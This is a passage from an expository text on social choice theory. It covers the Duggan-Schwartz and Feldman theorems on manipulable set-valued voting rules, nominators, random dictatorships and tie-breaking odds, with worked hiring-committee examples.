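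Duggan and Schwartz compare this definition with two others. The first would count a misreport as a manipulation if it is profitable for some pair of lotteries and some utility function. A voter could then "manipulate" without changing the set, by expecting the same tie to end better after a lie. The second would count a misreport only if a single utility function makes it profitable for all pairs of lotteries. Nonmanipulability is then so weak that the theorem fails, because with three voters and three alternatives the Condorcet rule satisfies all four conditions.

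### Taylor's version

In 2002 Alan Taylor restated the theorem without lotteries. Endriss (2017), in *Computational Social Choice*, uses his version:

*If there are at least three alternatives, every non-imposing set-valued rule that neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate has a nominator.*

As Endriss notes, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem follows directly. If a rule always returns one alternative, that alternative is both the best and the worst member of the set, so optimists and pessimists judge the set the same way. A nominator's favourite is then the only winner, so the nominator is a dictator.

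Ianovski proves that the two notions of manipulation agree. Taylor's statement is about a rule, and whether a rule has a nominator does not depend on the voters' beliefs. In the version with lotteries, however, the same rule might be safe under some beliefs and open to manipulation under others. Ianovski therefore calls a rule strategyproof if there are at least some beliefs under which no voter can gain, whatever his utilities. These beliefs must give the best and worst members of each set a positive chance, but they may give the others none.

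Suppose an optimist can manipulate the rule. The new set then contains some *b* that is better than *a*, the best member of the old set. Whatever the voter believes, *b* has some positive chance *δ* of winning. Choose positive utilities with *u*(*b*) > *u*(*a*)/*δ*. The new set is then worth more than *u*(*a*), while the old set is worth at most *u*(*a*).

If a pessimist can manipulate the rule, the old set's worst member *a* is worse than everything in the new set. Let *ε* be the chance that *a* wins from the old set. If the voter's utility is between 0 and 1 for everything better than *a* and below −1/*ε* for *a*, the old set has an expected utility below 0 and the new set has one of at least 0. So whenever an optimist or a pessimist can manipulate a rule, for any given beliefs some utility function makes the same misreport profitable.

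Conversely, suppose neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate the rule, and let each voter believe that the best and worst members of a set win with probability 1/2 each. A misreport cannot improve the best or the worst member, so it cannot raise the voter's expected utility. Duggan and Schwartz's lotteries must also give the members in between a chance, but they can be chosen separately for each pair of sets. A misreport still cannot raise expected utility if the lottery over the truthful set gives its best member a probability of at least 1/2 and the lottery over the new set gives its worst member a probability of at least 1/2.

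The theorem assumes only that a designer doesn't know whether a voter is an optimist or a pessimist, and so must guard against both. A single voter who had both attitudes at once would have inconsistent preferences. Ianovski and Wilson (2016), in *Manipulability of Consular Election Rules*, show this with a voter who ranks six candidates from *a* (best) to *f* (worst). As a pessimist he prefers {*c*, *d*} to {*a*, *e*}, because *d* is better than *e*. As an optimist he prefers {*b*, *f*} to {*c*, *d*}, because *b* is better than *c*. Together these preferences would put {*b*, *f*} above {*a*, *e*}, even though both its best and its worst candidates are worse.

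### The proof

Duggan and Schwartz use the rule to compare alternatives two at a time. They then apply a result related to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which is about combining individual rankings into a social ranking.

Nonmanipulability enters the proof only through one lemma. Suppose that the chosen set contains *x* and that one voter then changes his ranking. The new set must contain

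1. *x* or an alternative that his earlier ranking places below *x*, and
2. *x* or an alternative that his later ranking places above *x*.

If part 1 failed, the earlier ranking would place everything in the new set above *x*, so a pessimist with that ranking would gain by making the change. If part 2 failed, the later ranking would place everything in the new set below *x*, so an optimist with that ranking would gain by changing back. Part 2 implies that *x* stays in the set if a voter moves it to the top of his ranking.

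A top set is a group of alternatives that every voter ranks above all the others. If one exists, the rule returns only its members. To prove this, pick a member *x*. By citizens' sovereignty, there is a profile at which the rule returns *x*, perhaps with other alternatives. Let the voters switch one at a time to a common ranking with *x* first. By part 2, *x* stays in the returned set throughout, and by residual resoluteness the final returned set is {*x*}.

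Suppose the rule returns an alternative outside the top set at a profile with this top set. The voters again switch one at a time to the common ranking. By part 1, the set after each switch still contains that alternative or one the voter ranked even lower, which is also outside the top set. But the final set is {*x*}, so this is impossible.

An alternative *x* is *socially preferred* to *y* at a profile if the rule returns {*x*} after every voter moves both to the top two places without changing their order, however the voters rank everything else. This comparison depends only on how each voter orders *x* and *y*, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is also asymmetric, because the rule cannot return both {*x*} and {*y*} at the same profile.

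Under the omninomination rule, for example, *x* is socially preferred to *y* exactly when all voters rank *x* above *y*. On the hiring committee's profile, this holds only for *d* over *e*. If the rule instead returns the favourites of voters 1 and 2, only those two voters have to agree, so *b* and *d* are also socially preferred to *c*.

*Dominance.* If the rule returns {*x*} at some profile, *x* is socially preferred to every other alternative there. Suppose this fails for some *y*. Then there is a second profile at which all voters have *x* and *y* in the top two places, in the same order as at the first, but the rule does not return {*x*}. Let the voters switch one at a time from the second profile to the first. At some point, one voter's switch changes the result from a set containing another alternative *z* to {*x*}. By part 1, his earlier ranking places *x* below *z*. Only *y* can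 be above *x* in that ranking, so *z* is *y*. By part 2, his later ranking places *x* above *y*. But he orders *x* and *y* the same way in both rankings, a contradiction.

*Undomination among three.* Suppose that *x*, *y* and *z* are everyone's top three and the chosen set contains *x*. Then *y* is not socially preferred to *x*. To see this, let each voter in turn move *z* to third place. If the voter ranks *x* above *y*, this puts *x* first, so *x* stays in the set. If the voter ranks *y* above *x*, then either *z* or *x* is third. If *z* is third, nothing changes. If *x* is third, part 1 implies that the new set contains *x* or something below everyone's top three, and the top-set step rules out the second possibility, so *x* stays in the set. At the end, all voters have *x* and *y* in the top two places and the set still contains *x*, so it is not {*y*}.

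If all voters rank *x* above *y*, then *x* is socially preferred to *y* (unanimity). When the voters move both alternatives to the top, they all put *x* first, so {*x*} is a top set and the rule returns only *x*.

A blocker is a voter who, by ranking *x* above *y* when everyone else ranks *y* above *x*, always prevents *y* from being socially preferred to *x*. Under the four conditions, there is no such voter. Take any voter *i*. Since he is not a dictator, at some profile he ranks an alternative *x* first but the chosen set contains another alternative *y*. Let all the others switch to a common ranking with *y* first and *x* second, which keeps *y* in the set. Then let *i* switch to that ranking with *x* and *y* swapped.

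By part 1, the set still contains *y* or an alternative that *i* ranked below *y*, and that alternative cannot be *x*. Since *x* and *y* now form a top set, the rule must return *y*. By residual resoluteness it returns only *y*, and by dominance *y* is socially preferred to *x*, although *i* ranks *x* higher.

To show that social preference is transitive, suppose *x* is socially preferred to *y* and *y* to *z*. Let all voters move these three alternatives to the top without changing their order. The rule now returns only alternatives from these three. By the step on undomination, it can return neither *y* nor *z*, so it returns {*x*}. By dominance, *x* is socially preferred to *z*.

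Duggan and Schwartz finish by deriving a contradiction from a known result that, with at least three alternatives, no social preference can be asymmetric and transitive while satisfying independence, unanimity and the no-blocker condition. The proof of this result considers which groups prevail. A group prevails if, for any *x* and *y*, *x* is socially preferred to *y* whenever all its members rank *x* above *y*. By unanimity, the whole electorate prevails. A standard argument using transitivity shows that a group prevails if it wins on a single pair when everyone else opposes it.

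Suppose that two groups, *G* and *H*, both prevail. Consider a profile where the voters order three alternatives like this:

| Voters | Order |
|---|---|
| In both *G* and *H* | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Only in *G* | *z*, *x*, *y* |
| Only in *H* | *y*, *z*, *x* |
| In neither | *z*, *x*, *y* |

Everyone in *G* ranks *x* above *y*, and everyone in *H* ranks *y* above *z*. By transitivity, *x* is socially preferred to *z*. But only the voters in both groups rank *x* above *z*, so these voters prevail by themselves. (There must be such voters, because otherwise *x* would be socially preferred to *z* although everyone ranks *z* higher.) So there is a smallest prevailing group, which every other prevailing group contains. It has at least one member, and each member is a blocker, because if the rest of the electorate could defeat him on some pair, they would prevail without him.

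### From a dictator to a nominator

The proof uses residual resoluteness in the top-set step and the no-blocker step. Duggan and Schwartz point out that this condition is unnecessary if the rule is non-imposing and has no nominator, and they proved this variant in a 1993 version of their paper. Since the remaining conditions cannot all hold, a non-imposing rule that neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate must have a nominator, as Taylor's version states.

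The top-set step starts from a profile at which the rule returns {*x*}, which exists by non-imposition. The voters then switch one at a time to a common ranking with *x* first. If a voter's switch brought another alternative into the set, a pessimist whose true ranking was the new one would gain by reporting the old one, since that would give *x* alone. The set therefore remains {*x*} after every switch.

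For the no-blocker step, suppose that voter *i* is not a nominator. Then at some profile he ranks *x* first but the set does not contain *x*. Let all other voters switch to a common ranking with *y* first and *x* last. None of these switches can bring *x* into the set, because a pessimist who ranks *x* last would gain by switching back. Then let *i* switch to a ranking with *x* first and *y* second. This cannot bring in *x* either, because an optimist with his earlier ranking would gain from the switch. The set also cannot contain anything that *i* ranks below *y*. If it did, a pessimist with his ranking would gain by reporting *y* as his favourite, since everyone would then rank *y* first and the rule would return {*y*}. The set must therefore be {*y*}. By dominance, *y* is socially preferred to *x* even though *i* ranks *x* higher, so *i* is not a blocker.

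Every blocker is therefore a nominator, and so is every member of the smallest prevailing group. If that group has only one member, he is a dictator. To see why, suppose that he ranks *x* first but the rule returns a set that contains another alternative *y*. Let him move *y* to second place, and let everyone else move *y* to first place and *x* to second. The set still contains *y*, as in the no-blocker step. But he ranks *x* above *y* and prevails alone, so the rule must return {*x*}, which is a contradiction.

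A non-imposing rule that neither type of voter can manipulate thus has either a dictator or at least two nominators. If it also satisfies residual resoluteness, it must have a dictator. Suppose instead that there were two nominators, and that one of them ranked *y* first and *x* second while everyone else ranked *x* first and *y* second. Both alternatives would then be in the chosen set, which residual resoluteness forbids.

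Duggan and Schwartz also relax nonmanipulability, allowing voters to disagree about which alternatives can still win. They require only that, whenever an optimist or a pessimist would gain from a change, the best or the worst of the alternatives that the voter considers possible also improves. Geist calls this condition tailor-made for the proof and questions its usefulness.

A more interesting relaxation would permit misreports that only shrink the set. If every member of the set is a good choice for society, a voter who narrows it does no harm. Duggan and Schwartz leave this case open because the dominance step in their proof relies on forbidding such misreports.

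### Efficient rules without a dictator

With strict rankings, every ex post efficient rule is non-imposing, so Taylor's version applies to it. *If there are at least three alternatives, every ex post efficient rule that neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate has a nominator.* Efficiency also shortens the proof. The members of a top set Pareto-dominate everything outside it, so the top-set step needs neither citizens' sovereignty nor residual resoluteness.

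The conclusion cannot be strengthened to a dictator, and the omninomination rule is a counterexample. It is efficient for strict rankings, has no dictator when there are two or more voters, and gives neither optimists nor pessimists a reason to lie. An honest optimist already has his favourite in the set, so he cannot do better. For a pessimist, let *T* be the set of the other voters' favourites. The rule returns *T* together with the alternative he reports as his favourite. If he is honest, the worst member of this set is the worst member of *T*. A lie cannot remove anything from *T*, so it cannot improve the worst member.

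The same argument works for the rule that returns only the favourites of voters 1 and 2. For voter 1, *T* now contains just voter 2's favourite, and vice versa. Voter 3 has no influence and so cannot manipulate the rule. The rule is also efficient, but only voters 1 and 2 are nominators, whereas every voter is a nominator under the omninomination rule. Feldman proved that neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate the Pareto rule, under which every voter is also a nominator.

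If the rule must also be anonymous and one voter is a nominator, then every voter is a nominator, because exchanging the voters' rankings doesn't change the set. For the hiring committee, that leaves only the shortlists {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}.

### When a condition changes

Duggan and Schwartz test their assumptions by weakening or replacing them. In each row of the table, the rule on the right satisfies all the remaining conditions.

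| Change | Rule that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Drop residual resoluteness | Always return every alternative |
| Drop it, but strengthen citizens' sovereignty to non-imposition | Return the favourites of voters 1 and 2 |
| Drop it, but strengthen "no dictator" to "no nominator" | Return voter 1's favourite from one slate and voter 2's favourite from another |
| Let residual resoluteness allow sets of two | Return the favourites of voters 1 and 2 |
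| Apply residual resoluteness only when all rankings are the same | Return the favourites of voters 1 and 2 |
| Require one utility function to gain under all lotteries | Condorcet rule, with three voters and three alternatives |

Dropping residual resoluteness permits a rule whose outcome does not depend on the votes. Weakening it does not help, because the rule that returns two voters' favourites selects one alternative when everybody agrees and never more than two. Non-imposition and the absence of nominators are also needed together. If a rule is non-imposing but may have nominators, the same two voters can share the choice, and if it has no nominator but may be imposing, they can divide the alternatives between them.

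For example, the hiring committee could put *a* and *b* on one slate and *c*, *d* and *e* on the other. Voter 1 picks his favourite from the first slate and voter 2 picks his favourite from the second, which gives {*a*, *d*}. Neither can gain by lying, since each controls only his own pick. Voter 2's favourite, *b*, is not in the set, so he is not a nominator. Voter 1 is not a nominator either, because his favourite could be on the second slate. The rule needs at least two alternatives on each slate and always returns exactly two alternatives.

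A rule that works this way is not efficient. If all voters rank *a* first, it still returns the alternative voter 2 picks from his slate, even though *a* dominates that alternative.

Ianovski and Wilson found that divided slates are also an important exception when a rule must always fill two seats, as in the election of Rome's two consuls. Non-imposition is then impossible, so they require only that every alternative can win one of the seats. Unless the rule simply combines two single-winner rules with separate slates, immunity to optimists and pessimists again gives one voter great power, since he always gets his favourite of the pairs the rule can return.

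### How much power a nominator has

Having a nominator may seem like a mild defect. Under the omninomination rule, every voter is a nominator, so no voter has a privilege that the others lack, and none can keep another voter's favourite out of the set.

The trouble is that a nominator's power does not depend on how many people disagree with him. Suppose 99 voters rank *y* first and *x* last, while one voter ranks *x* first. If he is a nominator, *x* is in the chosen set. Under the omninomination rule the set is {*x*, *y*}, so if the committee draws lots with equal chances, *x* wins half the time, and it would do so even if a million voters ranked *y* first and *x* last.

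A sensible chair would pick *y*, and then the nominator's power would do little harm. But if the bylaws tell the chair to pick the shortlisted alternative with the most first places, the tie-break is fixed and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

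## Equal chances: why at most two voters count

If the hiring committee settles ties by drawing lots with equal chances, a voter can gain from some lies that neither an optimist nor a pessimist would tell. Feldman (1980) showed in *Strongly nonmanipulable multi-valued collective choice rules* that if rankings are strict and there are at least three alternatives, an efficient rule immune to all such lies must always return the favourite of one fixed voter or the favourites of two fixed voters. This result follows from an earlier theorem about voting by lottery.

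### Gibbard's random dictatorship theorem

A lottery rule takes a profile of strict rankings and gives each alternative a probability of winning. Even-chance rules are a special case.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives two examples of lottery rules that nobody can manipulate. In one, someone draws one of the voters' ballots at random from a hat, and its top-ranked alternative wins. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and an honest ballot then gives the voter his favourite.

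In the other example, the rule draws two alternatives at random and uses the submitted rankings to decide between them by majority. A voter who misreports the order of these two can only help the one he likes less. But this rule is inefficient. Even if all voters rank five alternatives the same way, the rule draws their two least favourite one time in ten, and one of these then wins.

The first example is a random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and selects his favourite alternative. In general, each voter *i* has a fixed weight *p*(*i*), which is his chance of being picked. The weights add up to 1 but need not be equal. An alternative's probability of winning is the total weight of the voters who rank it first.

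*If there are at least three alternatives and all rankings are strict, every lottery rule that is ex post efficient and strongly strategyproof is a random dictatorship.*

Ex post efficiency here means that a Pareto-dominated alternative has no chance of winning. Strong strategyproofness means the same as it does for even-chance rules. Gibbard credits this theorem to Hugo Sonnenschein, who derived it from Gibbard's more general result.

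### Why only favourites can win

Suppose one voter swaps *x* with *y*, the alternative just below it in his ranking. His top *k* alternatives form the same set before and after the swap, except for the one value of *k* where the set includes only one of *x* and *y*. When the set stays the same, the probability that the winner comes from it cannot change. If the swap raised it, a voter with the old ranking who cares almost only about this probability would gain by swapping. If the swap lowered it, such a voter with the new ranking would gain by swapping back. The swap can therefore shift probability only between *x* and *y*.

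With two voters, the theorem follows quickly. Suppose voter 1 ranks *a* first and voter 2 ranks *b* first.

1. Voter 1 lifts *b* to second place. None of his swaps involves *a*, so *a* keeps its probability. Now *b* dominates everything except *a*, so the probabilities of *a* and *b* add up to 1.
2. Voter 2 lifts *a* to second place. None of his swaps involves *b*, so *b* keeps its probability. The two probabilities still add up to 1, so *a* keeps its probability too.

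So *a* has the same probability at the end as at the start. If the voters make these changes in the opposite order, the same reasoning shows that *b*'s probability is also unchanged. Since the two probabilities add up to 1 at the end, they also did at the start, and no other alternative could win.

The split between *a* and *b* must also be the same for every other pair of different favourites. If voter 2 ranks *c* second and swaps it with *b*, *a* keeps its probability, so the weight of voter 1's favourite does not depend on which other alternative voter 2 likes best. The same holds with the voters' roles reversed. With at least three alternatives, the voters can get from any pair of different favourites to any other by changing one favourite at a time, without ever agreeing along the way.

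This last step fails with only two alternatives. A rule that picks *a* unless both voters prefer *b* is efficient and strongly strategyproof, but when the voters disagree, voter 1 gets his preferred alternative only if it is *a*.

For larger electorates, Gibbard proved that every strongly strategyproof lottery rule is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules. A unilateral rule depends on only one voter's ranking, and a duple rule can only choose between two fixed alternatives. Efficiency excludes the duple rules, because if everyone prefers *z* to both *x* and *y*, then *x* and *y* must both have probability zero, but a duple rule for *x* and *y* has to choose one of them.

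The unilateral rules in the mixture must always choose their voter's favourite. Suppose one of them gave *y* a chance although its voter prefers *x*. The other voters' rankings don't affect this rule, so *y* would keep its chance even if they all preferred *x* too. In that case *x* would dominate *y*, and the mixture would violate ex post efficiency.

### From a lottery to a shortlist

A random dictatorship with equal weights is anonymous and neutral, but it need not give the alternatives equal chances. If two of three voters rank *a* first and the third ranks *b* first, *a* wins with probability 2/3. An even-chance rule cannot produce this probability, because it gives two tied alternatives a chance of 1/2 each.

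Feldman's theorem follows by applying this observation to every voter. Take an even-chance rule that is efficient and strongly strategyproof. Gibbard's theorem gives each voter *i* a weight *p*(*i*). Suppose voter *i* alone ranks *a* first and all the others rank *b* first. Then *a* wins with probability *p*(*i*) and *b* with probability 1 − *p*(*i*). The chosen set can only be {*a*}, {*b*} or {*a*, *b*}, so *p*(*i*) is 1, 0 or 1/2. This holds for every voter, and the weights add up to 1, so either one voter has weight 1 or two voters have weight 1/2 each.

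*If there are at least three alternatives and all rankings are strict, an ex post efficient even-chance rule is strongly strategyproof only if it always returns the favourite of one fixed voter or always returns the favourites of two fixed voters.*

Both kinds of rule are strongly strategyproof, so the converse holds too. If a rule must return a single winner, the only possible weights are 0 and 1, and the same argument proves the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for efficient rules.

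With three or more voters, no rule of either kind is anonymous. Gibbard's theorem alone permits an anonymous rule, so it is the restriction to equal chances that makes fairness impossible. (A later section covers ties that voters expect to break with unequal odds.)

The theorem also holds for non-imposing rules. In his paper on the Pareto rule, Feldman proved that every non-imposing rule that satisfies the strong condition is efficient. The weak condition does not guarantee efficiency. His counterexample is a rule for two voters and three alternatives. It returns the voters' common favourite if they have one, their top two if they agree only on which alternative is worst, and all three otherwise. If voter 1 ranks *a*, *b*, *c* and voter 2 ranks *c*, *a*, *b*, it returns all three, although both voters prefer *a* to *b*. Voter 1 can get {*a*, *c*} by reporting *a*, *c*, *b*. This helps him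 if he finds *b* hardly better than *c* but hurts him if he likes *b* almost as much as *a*, so it violates only the strong condition.

Drawing the two voters at random for each decision can restore some fairness. Karmokar and colleagues study rules that choose the shortlist by lottery, for voters who report rankings of sets and expect each alternative in a set to have an equal chance. With at least four alternatives, every unanimous and strategyproof rule of this kind draws a pair of voters with fixed probabilities, possibly the same voter twice, and returns their favourites. Every voter can then have the same chance of being drawn, but at most two voters still determine each shortlist. Further rules become possible only with exactly three alternatives and at least four voters.

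### The neglected compromise

All three members of the hiring committee rank *d* second, but an efficient and strongly strategyproof lottery rule gives *d* no chance because nobody ranks it first. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a more extreme example, in which 1,000 voters each have a different favourite and all rank the same remaining alternative second. A random dictatorship can never choose that alternative.

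Suppose each committee member has a utility of 1 for his favourite, 0.9 for *d* and at most 0.1 for anyone else. If the rule returns {*a*, *b*}, the favourites of voters 1 and 2, the set is worth at most 0.55 to each of them and at most 0.1 to voter 3. All three would rather have *d* for certain. The set is still ex post efficient, because no candidate dominates *a* or *b*.

Gibbard also considered a stronger requirement, ex ante efficiency, which rules out any lottery if everyone prefers another, whatever utility functions the voters have. With at least three alternatives, the only strongly strategyproof lottery rules that meet it are dictatorships. So two voters can share the choice only if efficiency applies to the final winner and not to the lottery.

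Tolerating a little inefficiency does not help either. In *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) allow dominated alternatives a small chance of winning. With *m* alternatives, if this chance never exceeds (1 − *ε*)/*m*, a strongly strategyproof rule is a mixture in which a random dictatorship has a weight of at least *ε*. An even-chance rule gives every alternative it returns a chance of at least 1/*m*, so if it keeps dominated alternatives below 1/*m*, it never returns them, and Feldman's theorem applies in full.

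### Three voters and a profitable lie

The omninomination rule, which returns every voter's favourite, shows what goes wrong when a third voter counts. Suppose three voters choose among *a*, *b* and *c*, and their favourites are *a*, *a* and *b*. Voter 1 has a utility of 1 for *a*, 0.9 for *c* and 0 for *b*.

If he is honest, the rule returns {*a*, *b*}, which is worth 0.5 to him. If he reports *c* as his favourite, it returns {*a*, *b*, *c*}, which is worth (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.633. Voter 2 also ranks *a* first, so *a* stays in the set without his vote. He can therefore use his vote to add *c*, which lowers the chance of *b* from 1/2 to 1/3.

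The table compares this with three other rules at the same profile. It shows what each outcome is worth to voter 1.

| Rule | Voter 1 is honest | Voter 1 reports *c* |
|---|---|---|
| All favourites, equal chances | {*a*, *b*}: 0.5 | {*a*, *b*, *c*}: 0.633 |
| Favourite of one voter, drawn with equal chances | *a* 2/3, *b* 1/3: 0.667 | 1/3 each: 0.633 |
| Favourites of voters 1 and 2 | {*a*}: 1 | {*a*, *c*}: 0.95 |
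| Favourites of voters 1 and 3 | {*a*, *b*}: 0.5 | {*b*, *c*}: 0.45 |

A second vote for *a* adds nothing under the omninomination rule, but under the random dictatorship in the second row it raises the chance of *a* from 1/3 to 2/3, so voter 1 loses something by giving up that vote.

When only two voters count, neither can gain by lying at any profile. Suppose voter 2's favourite is *y*. If voter 1 also likes *y* best, honesty gives him *y* for certain. Otherwise, honesty gives him a 1/2 chance of his own favourite and a 1/2 chance of *y*. Naming a third alternative would replace his favourite with something he likes less, and naming *y* would make *y* certain. He cannot reduce the chance of *y* below 1/2, whereas under the omninomination rule he could do so by adding a third alternative.

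The committee could instead return an alternative alone if a majority ranks it first, and all favourites otherwise. This prevents the lie at the profile above, where voter 1 now gets {*a*} by being honest, but voter 1 can still gain by lying at other profiles. Suppose that voter 2 ranks *b* first and voter 3 ranks *c* first. If voter 1 is honest, the result is {*a*, *b*, *c*}, which is worth 0.633 to voter 1. If voter 1 reports *c* as the favourite, *c* has a majority and the result is {*c*}, which is worth 0.9.

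### Does one possible gain make a rule manipulable?

Voter 1's lie under the omninomination rule is not a manipulation in the weak sense, because it lowers the chance of *a* from 1/2 to 1/3. If his utility for *c* were only 0.1, honesty would still give him an expected utility of 0.5, but the lie would give him about 0.367.

The same is true of every lie under this rule. If nobody else ranks the voter's favourite first, a lie removes it from the set. If somebody else does, a lie either changes nothing or adds another alternative, which lowers the favourite's chance. A voter who cares almost only about his favourite therefore never gains by lying. Brandt and Lederer use a more general form of this argument to show that the omninomination rule is weakly strategyproof for strict rankings and any number of voters. The rule is also efficient, and every voter is a nominator. So with strict rankings,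 Feldman's conclusion depends on the strong condition. If voters may be indifferent, the weak condition is enough to leave at most two voters in control, as a later section explains.

This leaves the strong condition open to the familiar objection that perhaps no actual voter has utilities that make lying beneficial. Feldman wrote that this notion of nonmanipulability "does too much", since it allows efficiency only when one or two voters are in charge.

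The defence is again that the designer does not know the voters' utilities. The lie in the three-voter example also does not require an unusual voter. If voter 1 has utility 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*, voter 1 gains from the lie whenever *c* has utility above 0.5. The lie is risky, though, if voter 1 is unsure how voter 2 will vote. If voter 2 ranks *b* first, the lie gives {*b*, *c*} instead of {*a*, *b*}, and voter 1 is worse off.

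An even-chance rule leaves at most two voters in control even if it asks voters for their utilities. Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished paper that every strategyproof and unanimous lottery rule is a random dictatorship, even if it can use reported utilities, and Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof. The derivation of Feldman's theorem then works as before. Other lottery rules become possible if a voter's utilities for any two alternatives must be either equal or at least some minimum amount apart. But as this minimum shrinks to zero, any sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship wherever it has a limit.

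One can also choose a condition between the weak and the strong one that protects a rule only against voters who are likely to exist. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) requires strategyproofness only for a chosen set of utility functions. He argues that some utility functions are implausible, for example because voters are unlikely to value very different alternatives almost equally.

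One of the rules he studies is the majority version of the omninomination rule described above. With three alternatives, nobody can manipulate it if every voter prefers his favourite to his second choice by at least as much as he prefers his second choice to his third. On a scale from 0 for the third choice to 1 for the favourite, the second choice must then be worth at most 0.5. With more alternatives, the favourite's lead over the second choice must be at least the sum of the second choice's leads over all the lower ones. If there are five alternatives and the bottom three are worth 0, the second choice can be worth at most 0.25.

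Lederer also proves a limit that applies to all efficient lottery rules. Suppose the chosen set of utility functions includes some for which the gap between the top two alternatives is at most *ε*/2 times the gap between the second and the third. If *ℓ* of the *n* voters rank an alternative first, no efficient rule that is strategyproof for this set can guarantee that alternative a probability of more than *ℓ*/*n* + *ε*. This is only *ε* more than it would get if the committee drew one voter at random and chose that voter's favourite. A committee with two excellent applicants and three poor ones may well have members who are almost indifferent between the top two, and a designer who expects this cannot dismiss the strong condition on the grounds that such voters don't exist.

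## Unequal or subjective tie-breaking odds

Under Feldman's theorem, two voters can share the choice because everyone expects the committee to break ties by drawing lots with equal chances. If the committee breaks ties with a second round of interviews, some candidates are more likely to win than others, and the members may disagree about which ones. A rule that returns two fixed voters' favourites can then be manipulated, which leaves dictatorship as the only efficient strategyproof rule.

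### Nominating the stronger candidate

Under conditional expected utility, voters rescale their prior probabilities to sum to 1 over the chosen set. Suppose the prior is 0.1 for *a*, 0.3 for *b* and 0.6 for *c*, and the rule always returns the favourites of voters 1 and 2. Voter 2 likes *b* best. Voter 1 assigns utility 1 to *a*, 0.9 to *c* and 0 to *b*. If he is honest, the rule returns {*a*, *b*}, and *a* wins with probability 0.1/0.4. If he names *c* instead, the rule returns {*b*, *c*}, and *c* wins with probability 0.6/0.9.

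| | Honest: {*a*, *b*} | Naming *c*: {*b*, *c*} |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of *b*, unequal prior | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Worth to voter 1, unequal prior | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Chance of *b*, equal odds | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Worth to voter 1, equal odds | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Voter 1 cannot keep *b* out of the set, but he can choose the other candidate in it. His favourite would probably lose the tie-break to *b*, while *c* would probably win it. If the odds were equal, *b* would win half the time against either candidate, so he would have no reason to name anyone but his favourite.

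Rodríguez Álvarez (2025), in *Strategy-Proof Social Choice Correspondences and Single-Peaked Preferences*, describes a trade-off between getting one's favourite into the set and influencing the chances of the other members. In his example with two voters, the first voter's favourite has a prior probability below 1/4, and the other two alternatives split the rest equally. The first voter values his worst alternative at 0 and his best at 1. If the second voter nominates the first voter's worst alternative, the first voter gains by naming his second choice instead of his favourite whenever he values that second choice above 0.8.

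The example with *a*, *b* and *c* also has a general form. Let *t* be voter 1's utility for *c*, and keep his utilities of 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*. He gains by naming *c* if

*t* > *λ*(*a*)(*λ*(*b*) + *λ*(*c*)) / [*λ*(*c*)(*λ*(*a*) + *λ*(*b*))].

With the prior above, the right-hand side is 0.375. It is below 1 exactly when *λ*(*c*) > *λ*(*a*). So if any two alternatives have different prior probabilities, a voter who slightly prefers the less probable one may gain by naming the more probable one. A rule that returns two voters' favourites is therefore strategyproof only if all alternatives have the same prior probability.

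Any inequality in the odds makes the rule fail the test, but if the inequality is small, few voters would have a reason to lie. For example, if the prior is 0.33 each for *a* and *b* and 0.34 for *c*, voter 1 gains only if *c* is worth more than about 0.985 to him.

### Ballots that rank sets

A designer might hope to do better by collecting more information. In *Strategy-proof social choice correspondences*, Barberà, Dutta and Sen therefore let voters report an ordering of all the non-empty sets of alternatives. Each ordering must come from some utility function and some prior. With three alternatives there are seven sets to order. A voter with utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for *a*, *b* and *c* and prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 submits this ballot, from best to worst:

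{*c*}, {*b*, *c*}, {*b*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*a*}.

With equal odds, the three middle sets would each be worth 2 to him, and he would report a tie. But his best set is always his favourite alone, since adding any other alternative lowers the average.

These ballots make strategyproofness easier to define. Each voter's ordering compares every pair of sets, so the definition doesn't need to cover moves between incomparable sets. A voter manipulates the rule if, by misreporting his ordering, he obtains a set that his true ordering places higher.

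Set orderings also allow more rules. A rule that uses only rankings of alternatives is a special case that must return the same set whenever voters rank the single alternatives the same way in two profiles of ballots. Other rules based on set orderings can respond to differences that don't appear in those rankings. With equal odds, for example, a voter who puts {*b*} above {*a*, *c*} reveals that *b* is worth more to him than the average of *a* and *c*.

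Despite this freedom, the theorem leaves very few rules:

*Suppose there are at least three alternatives and voters report orderings of sets. If each voter may have any prior, every unanimous and strategyproof rule is dictatorial. If all voters expect equal odds, the only other possible rules return the favourites of two fixed voters.*

The paper's abstract states the assumption as non-imposition, which implies unanimity for strategyproof rules. Suppose the rule returns {*a*} at some profile, and a voter switches to an ordering with {*a*} at the top. The rule must still return {*a*}, since otherwise the voter would gain by switching back. Once all voters have switched, they all rank {*a*} first and the rule returns it. Every ex post efficient rule is non-imposing, so the theorem also applies to efficient rules.

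Barberà, Dutta and Sen (2005) published a one-page *Corrigendum to "Strategy-proof social choice correspondences"*. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan still state both parts of the theorem in the form given here, and their results on lotteries imply the part about arbitrary priors.

The extra information on the ballots therefore does not help. For example, if the hiring committee expects equal odds, all three ballots may rank the compromise {*d*} above {*a*, *b*}, but a rule that returns the favourites of voters 1 and 2 still returns {*a*, *b*}. A strategyproof rule that responded to this agreement would violate the theorem.

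### When everyone shares the same prior

If voters may hold any prior, a voter can also lie by reporting an ordering that comes from a prior he does not hold. A designer who knows the voters' common prior could reject such ballots. More rules might then be strategyproof, because voters would have fewer possible lies.

In *Strategy-proof social choice correspondences for conditional expected utility maximizers*, Rodríguez Álvarez finds that for generic priors, meaning all but exceptional ones, only dictatorial rules are strategyproof and unanimous. If the common prior gives all alternatives the same probability, rules that return the best alternatives of two fixed voters are also possible. This restriction therefore holds even when voters agree on the odds and the designer knows exactly what they believe.

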